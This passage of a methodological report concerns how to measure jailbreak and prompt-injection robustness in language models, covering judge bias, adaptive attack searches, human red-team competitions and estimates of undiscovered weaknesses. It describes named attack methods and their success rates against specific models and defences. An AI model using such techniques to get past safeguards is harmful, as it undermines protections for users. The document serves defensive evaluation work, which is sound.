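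The two studies used different Llama versions and different tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A forced choice may also reveal a slight preference that disappears when nearly every answer gets a high rating.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of related models' answers more easily. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though they do not claim that predictability caused the effect. Not every study finds a family effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) estimated the preference for Llama, Qwen and Sarvam answers after subtracting the human ratings and the other judges' average deviation from those ratings. All three estimates were within 0.04 standard deviations of zero.

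Even if judges are well known to favour related models in quality ratings, that bias could make a jailbreak judge err in either direction. The judge might call a harmful answer safe, which would make the target look more robust. But if it is instructed to rate how complete and useful the forbidden help is, the same bias could lead it to count a vague answer as a jailbreak.

### Evidence from judgements of harm

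Studies of harmfulness judgements are fewer and give mixed results. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude rate the psychological safety of chatbot replies. Gemini rated its own replies 4.14 on average, and the other two judges rated them 3.16. But Gemini was also the most lenient judge overall, averaging 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. That general leniency accounts for about 0.7 points of the one-point gap. The remaining 0.3 may be family bias, or Gemini may be especially lenient towards poor replies, whoever wrote them.

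*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that individual judges gave each model. It found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own families. A comparison of overall failure rates could still miss a modest bias.

Another test could not have detected some forms of family bias, even though its results appear to rule out such bias. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether replies from simulated counsellors were harmful. They agreed on 60.3% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5. These similar rates do not show that the judges were unbiased, because if each judge had been equally lenient towards its own family, both rates would have fallen by a similar amount.

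The closest match to a jailbreak test is *ADVERSA* (2026), in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges, so each conversation had one judge that was also its target. The experiment had only 15 conversations, too few to show whether models judge their own answers differently, and the paper leaves open the direction of any bias.

### Changing only the judge

The choice of judge can matter a great deal even when the effect doesn't come from using related models. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports their success rates. They ran 25 categories of attack on Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and scored the same answers twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, which mostly look for fixed words and patterns, and once with Grok-4.1.

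The two evaluations disagreed on between 1.3% and 97% of answers, depending on the category. The disagreement rate exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six. The success rate can change by at most the disagreement rate, and it changes by less when disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

To test which evaluation was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 independently judge the answers in the 22 categories. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's own evaluators did so 72% of the time, although Garak's did better in four categories. The team estimates that the choice of evaluator can shift a reported success rate by up to 33 points in either direction. GPT-5.2 is also a model judge, but it matched one human annotator's labels on 93% of 200 answers.

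GPT-5.2 also has the same developer as one of the targets, GPT-5-mini. The published accuracy figures combine the three targets, so they do not show whether GPT-5.2 misjudged GPT-5-mini's responses more often than those of the other two. The study is strong evidence that success rates depend on the judge, but it does not test whether judges are biased when they assess related models.

### Whether a reworded request still asks for the same help

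An attacker can also distort a test by changing the request. For example, it might turn "How do I fold a paper aeroplane?" into "What should a teacher know about paper aeroplanes?" If the target replies with advice on classroom safety, a judge that sees only the new question may count the attack as a success. A refusal of the new question is also weak evidence of how the target would handle the original request.

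Scoring the answer against the original goal prevents the false success, because advice on classroom safety contains no folding instructions. But the judge then records a failed attack, which counts as the target resisting a request it never received. The tester therefore has to check the prompt as well as the answer.

The most direct check is to have people compare each rewording with the original without knowing which model wrote it. *DARWIN* (2026) gives GPT-4o rules for this comparison that human reviewers could also use. The disguised prompt must keep the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential constraints. Sharing a topic or keywords with the original is not enough, nor is keeping only part of the request. The reviewer must judge the new prompt only on what it supports, without using the original to fill gaps.

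A multiple-choice test is easier to score but less strict. In *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025), GPT-4o read a disguised prompt and picked the original from 22 harmful requests, with a mean accuracy of 86.59% on 20 samples. Since each request came from a different category, the topic alone might often have revealed the answer. A softened question about paper aeroplanes would still match the aeroplane request better than the other 21. Adding milder versions of the same request to the list would make the test more informative.

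Automated similarity scores can also misjudge whether a paraphrase keeps the original request. Many of them convert each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. "How do I stop pupils folding paper aeroplanes?" is close to the original in topic and vocabulary but asks for the opposite. A long story that ends with a real request for folding instructions may score lower, because most of its words concern the story. A strict cut-off could therefore discard disguised versions of the original request and keep harmless questions. Similarity scores are better suited to choosing which prompts people should read first.

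Word overlap is no safer, because prompts can look alike but differ in meaning. Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Progressive Red Teaming*, trained one of their models on 10,000 pairs of such prompts. Their results also show that automated success rates can differ widely from human judgement. On GPT-4o, a rewriting method called ReNeLLM had an automated success rate of 82.1%, but people rated only 35% of the results as successful. The team's own method had an automated rate of 59.4% and a human-rated one of 50%, so it ranked above ReNeLLM only in the human ratings. Changed requests or errors in judging the answers could have contributed to the gap.

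### Whether the answer would actually work

An answer can address the original goal and still be useless because its instructions are wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, propose counting an answer as a jailbreak only if it is relevant to the goal, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Their method, Sequential Epistemic and Action-Level Validation (SEAV), has four stages:

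1. A model divides the answer into steps, keeping the original wording.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each step, and checks whether the step is correct and relevant to the goal.
3. If the order matters, it shuffles the steps, works out which ones depend on others, and checks the original order against the result.
4. It combines the findings into a score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.25 counts as a jailbreak.

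For folding a paper aeroplane, the third stage would reject instructions that fold down the wings before making the centre crease they depend on.

The team compared SEAV with five other methods, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model for all of them. One test used 154 deceptive answers that models had written to sound harmful while giving false information. Another used 262 answers that people had labelled as jailbreaks or failures. StrongREJECT scores an answer against a rubric, and JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores each one. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate.

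| Method | Deceptive answers counted as jailbreaks | Precision on human-labelled answers | Recall on human-labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 57.8% | 93.6% | 75.9% |
| Direct judgement with web search | 57.1% | 91.8% | 76.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 84.7% | 100.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 90.5% | 65.0% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 90.3% | 71.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 85.7% | 97.4% |

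SEAV did best on the deceptive answers but still accepted more than two fifths of them. Nobody checked that every deceptive answer was false, so some may have been correct by accident. On the human-labelled answers, SEAV's overall accuracy was 91.6%, about the same as StrongREJECT's 92.0%. Recall ranged from 65% to 100% across methods using the same judge model, so a method's instructions can change the detection rate as much as the supposed family effect in the invented example.

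The choice of judge model also matters. When Zhipu's GLM-5 replaced Gemini and used a separate search service, SEAV accepted only 18.2% of the deceptive answers. Changing the search service alone changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues also applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four existing datasets had labelled as jailbreaks. It rejected 51.0% of those from JailbreakBench, 34.7% from WildGuardMix, 22.1% from GPTFuzz and none from JailbreakQR. These figures measure disagreement with the original labels, and no independent reviewer decided whether SEAV or the labels were right. SEAV tends to accept instructions that are correct but too vague to follow.

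Whether a wrong answer should count as a success depends on the claim being tested. In the human labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer is labeled harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. These labels suit claims about whether the target refuses, while SEAV suits claims about whether it gives usable help.

### When one model rewrites, filters and judges

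When one model does every job, a single misunderstanding can produce a result that appears well checked. Suppose the forbidden request is "How do I fold a dart?", where "dart" means a kind of paper aeroplane, but the attacker interprets the word as the stitched fold that shapes a piece of clothing.

1. As the rewriter, the model sets the question in a tailor's workshop.
2. As the filter, it compares the new prompt with the original and finds that both ask about sewing.
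3. The target explains how to fold the cloth.
4. As the judge, the model compares this answer with the original goal and records a jailbreak.

If the target had refused, the log would show successful resistance to a request for paper aeroplane instructions. Scoring against the original goal does not help, because the model misreads the goal each time. A target related to the model may share the misunderstanding, and its response may not reveal the error.

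Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewordings change the request, and the target answers all 100. A filter that misses 20% of them lets 20 through. A judge that also misses 20%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, wrongly passes about four of those 20. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the filter, it passes all 20.

A judge that makes the same factual error as its target will also accept an answer based on that error, and Goel and colleagues' work on overlapping mistakes suggests that this can happen across model families. SEAV's web searches provide some outside evidence, but one model still interprets the results and gives the final score. SEAV's first stage, which extracts the steps from an answer, can also introduce errors. A different model, Kimi K2.5, compared 322 answers with their extracted steps and marked 9% of the extractions as having changed the meaning.

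Using judges from several families reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Human reviewers therefore need to see some of the prompts and answers that all the models agree on, as well as the disputed ones. For each goal, a person can also write down in advance what the request means and what an answer must contain to count as forbidden help. In the dart example, a note that the goal concerns folded paper would let the filter reject the tailor's question before it reached the target.

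## Checking an attack set against other attackers

Careful judging can show that the recorded jailbreaks are real, but not which ones the attacker missed. To learn that, a tester has to compare the attack set with jailbreaks found by other attackers, or run the same attacker on a target with known weaknesses.

### An unrelated attacker of similar strength

Suppose prompts written by a model related to the target succeed on 6 of 100 goals. The tester then gives the same goals, instructions and query budget to a held-out attacker, which was not used to train the target or build the original set, and this attacker succeeds on 18. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 21 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the new attacker may simply be more skilled.

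As in the crossed design, the tester can run both attackers on an unrelated third model to check whether a difference in skill explains the gap. The prompts that worked only for the held-out attacker are often more useful than the size of the gap. If most of them use an approach that the related attacker never tried, the tester has found a blind spot in the related attacker and can add that approach to its instructions.

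If the held-out attacker also succeeds on only six goals, the relative probably has no large blind spot of its own. The two attackers may still share one, since capable models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. The target also must not have trained on any of the held-out attacker's prompts. In several of OpenAI's held-out tests, GPT-5.6 had never seen the test prompts but had trained on others by the same author.

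### An adaptive attack

A fixed set of prompts may fail only because nobody adjusted them to the target, so the next check is a fresh search against the target itself. Nasr and colleagues built such a search for their tests of 12 defences. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a sample of earlier attempts, with the target's replies and another model's scores out of ten, and it proposed new attempts. A program ran these on the target, saved the results and drew the next sample from the saved results, for up to 800 queries per scenario.

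The table compares this search with a fixed attack template from a public benchmark, on four models without added defences. All the attacks are prompt injections. The median includes only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Target | Fixed template | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
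| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections. This training made successful attacks slower for the search to find but prevented hardly any of them, although results from the fixed template suggest that it removed most of the risk. The search also succeeded in three quarters of GPT-5 Mini's scenarios, even though that model looks invulnerable in the first column.

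Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and one of the targets, and it broke its own defences as easily as Llama's. Sharing a model with the target evidently did not stop it from finding weaknesses, though the team did not run the same search with a different, equally skilled model as the attacker.

The team's attacks on jailbreak defences had similar results. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples, on every goal in a standard jailbreak benchmark. Separate filter models, which try to detect injections, did little better. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

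Even an adaptive attack is limited to what its author thinks of trying. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attempts from the search and noticed many known strategies but none that was completely new.

### Human red-teamers

People may try things that no language model would. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 participants wrote injections against several models and defences for cash prizes. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants together succeeded in all 29.

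The comparison is less one-sided than those figures suggest, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, while the search had only one run in each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done much better, since results varied a lot from run to run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

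The 100% therefore shows that every scenario had a weakness, including those in which the search found nothing, but not that a typical person attacks better than a model. Human attackers are most useful to a tester for finding weaknesses that the automated set missed, and a single success is enough to reveal one.

A human success rate is harder to interpret. Participants differ widely in skill, and many submissions in an open competition come from beginners or from people who keep repeating one attempt. Equal numbers of queries also do not mean equal effort, because a human attempt takes far more work than an automated one. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers how the defence works, which brings the test closer to the worst case. They also advise researchers who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand.

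### A control target

All these checks compare attackers with one another, so they cannot reveal a weakness that every attacker misses. Testing the attackers on a control target, whose weaknesses the tester already knows, can reveal some of these gaps.

A developer may already have a set of known weaknesses to test attackers against. Suppose outsiders found 20 separate weaknesses in an earlier version of its model, and the developer has since repaired them. The developer runs its related attacker on the old version, with the usual instructions and budget, and the attacker finds eight of the 20. An unrelated attacker finds 15, including seven of those eight, so neither attacker finds the remaining four.

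The related attacker's detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. At that rate, if the attacker searches the new version and finds nothing, the developer has fair evidence against many remaining weaknesses but poor evidence against a single one. If one weakness remained, the attacker would have a 60% chance of missing it. If five remained and the attacker found each one independently, it would have about an 8% chance of missing them all (0.6^5).

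The 40% is probably too optimistic, because the weaknesses that outsiders found are likely to be the easier ones. If descriptions of them have appeared online, the attacker may also have learned about them in training. A control is uninformative if any attacker would succeed on it, so the tester should include weaknesses that take some skill to find.

The opposite control is a target that cannot give forbidden help, such as a program that answers every prompt with a soup recipe. Any jailbreak recorded against it is an error by the judge.

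### Whether rankings survive a change of attacker

Many readers of a safety test want to know which model is safest. An attacker can miss some weaknesses and still rank the models correctly if it misses about the same share on each. A tester can check whether this holds by repeating the comparison with other attackers.

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) compared attack sets from different models in a test for offensive answers about women. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions, four chatbots answered them all, and a classifier scored the answers for toxicity. The questions were not jailbreaks, but the same design could easily be applied to jailbreaks.

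| Role | Models |
|---|---|
| Wrote the questions | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 3 70B Instruct, Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Flan-T5 XXL |
| Answered them | Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen 2 7B Instruct |

Llama 3 8B Instruct looked the worst of the four chatbots on questions from all seven writers combined, but the best on Mistral's questions alone. A developer who used Mistral as the only attacker would have picked the chatbot that looked worst overall.

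The reversal must have happened because the questions suited some targets better than others. Mistral attacking itself could have moved only Mistral up or down the ranking, but Llama 3 also overtook Llama 2 and Qwen, neither of which is related to Mistral.

The full panel's results may also be biased. Four of the seven writers are Llama models, and Vicuna descends from one. If models are good at finding their relatives' weaknesses, a panel with so many Llama relatives would make Llama 3 look worse than it is. Zollo and colleagues also sampled Llama 3's answers at a higher temperature than the other chatbots', which could have raised its toxicity with every writer. Neither problem weakens the evidence that the ranking was unstable, since each chatbot kept the same settings throughout.

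In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the attack method instead of the attacking model. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks as working programs and ran them on ten targets, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so the helper model differed between attacks. The default helper for one attack, ABJ, was GPT-4o-mini.

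Success rates varied widely between attacks. The attacks' average success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but TAP and five others never succeeded, while JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded 94% of the time. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, with an average of 9.1%, and JAIL-CON-CIT never succeeded against it. But Mousetrap, which hides a request behind a series of decoding steps, succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 82% of the time.

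That last result reverses the order of the two models. Fang and colleagues classify five of the attacks as sampling, because they try many independent variants of a prompt. These five had an average success rate of 50.9% against GPT-5.1. The two versions of JAIL-CON reached 94% and 90%, so the rates of the other three add up to only about 71%. Mousetrap is one of those three, so its success rate against GPT-5.1 was at most about 71%.

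Fang and colleagues also report that the best search method depends on the target. Attacks that revise prompts in response to the target's answers did better than sampling against GPT-4 (71.5% versus 45.0%) but worse against GPT-5.1 (26.8% versus 50.9%). The GPT-5.1 result depends heavily on two versions of one sampling attack, JAIL-CON. Without them, sampling attacks average 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback. The general warning about relying on one attack method still holds, but the evidence that GPT-5.1 is especially vulnerable to sampling is weak.

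The attacks in that study had unequal budgets. PAIR, for example, used far more tokens per request than several attacks with competitive success rates. The results therefore compare the methods as their inventors used them, not with equal budgets.

In a study of more recent models, the ranking stayed mostly the same when the attack method changed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the attacks. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The table gives the success rates of TAP and of PAP, which rewords a request once using a persuasion technique. The last two columns leave out attempts where the target returned nothing.

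| Target | Attacker | TAP | PAP | TAP, answered only | PAP, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-32B | 8.52% | 3.00% | 10.13% | 3.07% |
| Fable 5 | Qwen3-32B | 5.02% | 0.42% | 9.74% | 0.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.75% | 7.63% | 12.07% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 did best and Fable 5.1 worst with both methods. Under TAP, however, Opus 4.8 led Fable 5.1 by only 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance. The paper in one passage calls PAP the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but in its results TAP was the most effective against all three models.

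The strongest method varied with the subject of the request. On criminal and economic requests, PAP succeeded more often than TAP against Fable 5.1 (15.7% vs. 11.3%). On cybersecurity requests, PAIR succeeded more often than TAP against Opus 4.8 (18.5% vs. 11.4%). The ranking of the models also varied. On cybersecurity requests, TAP and PAP attacks combined succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, although attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 overall.

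The change of attacker is a bigger problem for the comparison. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same Qwen model, but Fable 5.1 faced a newer one. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of all methods about equally, whereas the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was much larger for PAP. That argument is doubtful, because a stronger attacker should help PAP more than TAP. PAP makes one attempt without feedback, so its success depends on the attacker's first wording, while TAP lets a weaker attacker revise its attempts.

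It would still be surprising if switching from one Qwen model to another of similar size made PAP succeed 18 times as often. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size and says that attacking Fable 5 with the newer Qwen model would settle the question.

Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8, and its advantage under TAP almost disappears when empty replies are excluded. However, the columns for answered attempts do not compare the models on the same prompts, and Fable 5 may have answered mainly the milder ones. An empty reply also prevents harm, so the rates over all attempts better measure what an attacker would obtain.

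The ranking of models can also change between scenarios when the attackers are human. In one scenario of the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 14.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Grok 4 and 4.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another, the rates were 10.9% for Grok 4 and 28.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Coverage and diversity

Rankings change partly because every attack set tests some approaches heavily and others hardly at all. Coverage is the share of subjects and approaches an attack set tests from a list the tester draws up beforehand. It therefore cannot reveal an approach that nobody thought to list.

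The classification in *Jailbreak Foundry* can serve as such a list. It sorts attacks by four kinds of search and five kinds of disguise, giving 20 combinations. The 30 attacks fill only 12 of these, and seven attacks share one combination, in which the attacker sends a coded or scrambled request without searching for alternatives. Only three attacks present the request in a formal structure such as code or an equation. These three succeeded against GPT-5.1 an average of 65.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for coded or scrambled requests, so a set without them would have missed one of the model's weakest areas. On GPT-OSS-120B, the same three averaged 2.1%, so leaving them out would have made that model look slightly worse.

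A large number of attempts does not ensure good coverage. Franco tried six fixed disguises on every request, making 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, and found 80 jailbreaks. TAP ran one search per request and found 667.

Diversity is how much the prompts differ from one another. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* measures the diversity of successful attacks by counting the different source requests they came from and by averaging how similar the attacks are to each other in meaning. A lower average similarity means a more varied set.

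Both measures describe the text of the prompts, not the weaknesses they exploit. Suppose an attacker writes 100 prompts asking for paper aeroplane instructions, each set in a different fictional scene, such as a museum, a ship or a wedding. The prompts differ in subject and vocabulary, so their average similarity may be low, but they may all work because the target is less likely to refuse requests framed as fiction. Conversely, two prompts that differ by a single phrase can exploit different weaknesses if that phrase claims official authority.

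The same paper shows why counting successes is different from counting weaknesses. Its program combines a harmful request with jailbreak tactics from a large collection and never reuses a combination that has already worked. In 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, the program's more aggressive setting succeeded 4,500 times. Each success used a different combination, but that does not mean Llama 3 had 4,500 separate weaknesses.

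Developers can test whether two prompts exploit the same weakness by checking whether one repair stops both. The developer trains a copy of the target to refuse the museum stories and then tries the ship stories. If the ship stories now fail too, while claims of authority work as often as before, the museum and ship stories exploit the same weakness. An easier but rougher method is to run all the prompts on several other models and group together those that succeed and fail on the same models.

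### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Once a tester can tell weaknesses apart, they can use the overlap between two attackers' findings to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one attacker finds 30 weaknesses in a target, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists.

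1. The first attacker found 18 of the second attacker's 24 weaknesses, or 75%.
2. If the second list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first attacker found about 75% of the total.
3. Since 75% of the total is 30, the total is about 40.
4. Together the attackers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain.

As a formula, with n₁ and n₂ for the two attackers' findings and m for the overlap, the estimated total is

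N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the overlap were 9 instead of 18, the estimate would be 30 × 24 / 9 = 80. The two attackers would have found 45 weaknesses between them, leaving about 35 undiscovered. A smaller overlap also makes the estimate much less certain. With a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers, the 95% confidence interval ends at about 45 when the overlap is 18 and runs from about 47 to 106 when it is 9.

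The method assumes that finding a weakness with one attacker makes it no more likely that the other will find it too. Related attackers are likely to break this assumption. Suppose the target has 80 weaknesses, but the two attackers share habits that prevent either from finding 40 of them. They search the other 40 independently, and one finds 30 while the other finds 24. The expected overlap is 30 × 24 / 40 = 18, so the formula gives an estimate of 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, which is the number of weaknesses this pair can find but only half of the total.

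Unrelated attackers can cause a milder form of the same error, because some weaknesses are easy for everyone to find. A tester should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum. But the result can also be too high if the attackers specialise. An attacker that writes only stories and another that writes only claims of authority may find almost none of the same weaknesses, even when together they have found nearly all of them.

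The estimate also depends on how reviewers match the weaknesses. If strict reviewers accept only nine of the 18 matches, the estimate rises from 40 to 80. Reviewers should agree on the matching rule before they see the lists, and the tester should show how the estimate changes under a looser or stricter rule.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge a success rate only if they know how the tester obtained it. For tests with model-written attacks, a report needs at least the following.

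| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Exact version, developer, base model and later training; any known relation to the target; whether the target trained on its prompts |
| Refusals | Goals for which the attacker refused, wrote something unusable or changed the request; empty replies from the target |
| Budget | Maximum queries, rounds and restarts per goal; whether the rate counts attempts or goals |
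| Selection | Which prompts the tester kept, which models they had worked on, and how many the tester discarded |
| Judge | Model and instructions, threshold for success, and error rates against human labels for each target |
| Results | Successes and totals for every attacker and target, with confidence intervals |

Franco's study shows why it matters to report the attackers and the judging thresholds. It names the attackers, so readers can see that Fable 5.1 faced a different one. It also gives results at several thresholds, and Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.1, looks least robust if one or two votes out of five are enough to count an attack as successful.

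A report should give each attacker's results separately. In the earlier example, the related attacker succeeded on 6% of goals, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 12%, and the unrelated attacker on 18%, with an interval of about 12% to 27%. The average, 12%, describes neither attacker. If the two attackers together achieved 20 of the 100 goals, 20% is more useful than the average because it is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

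These intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of attacker, and results from two attackers indicate very little about how well a third would do. A report can show how much its attackers differ by giving the lowest and highest rates among them and listing the weaknesses that only one of them found.
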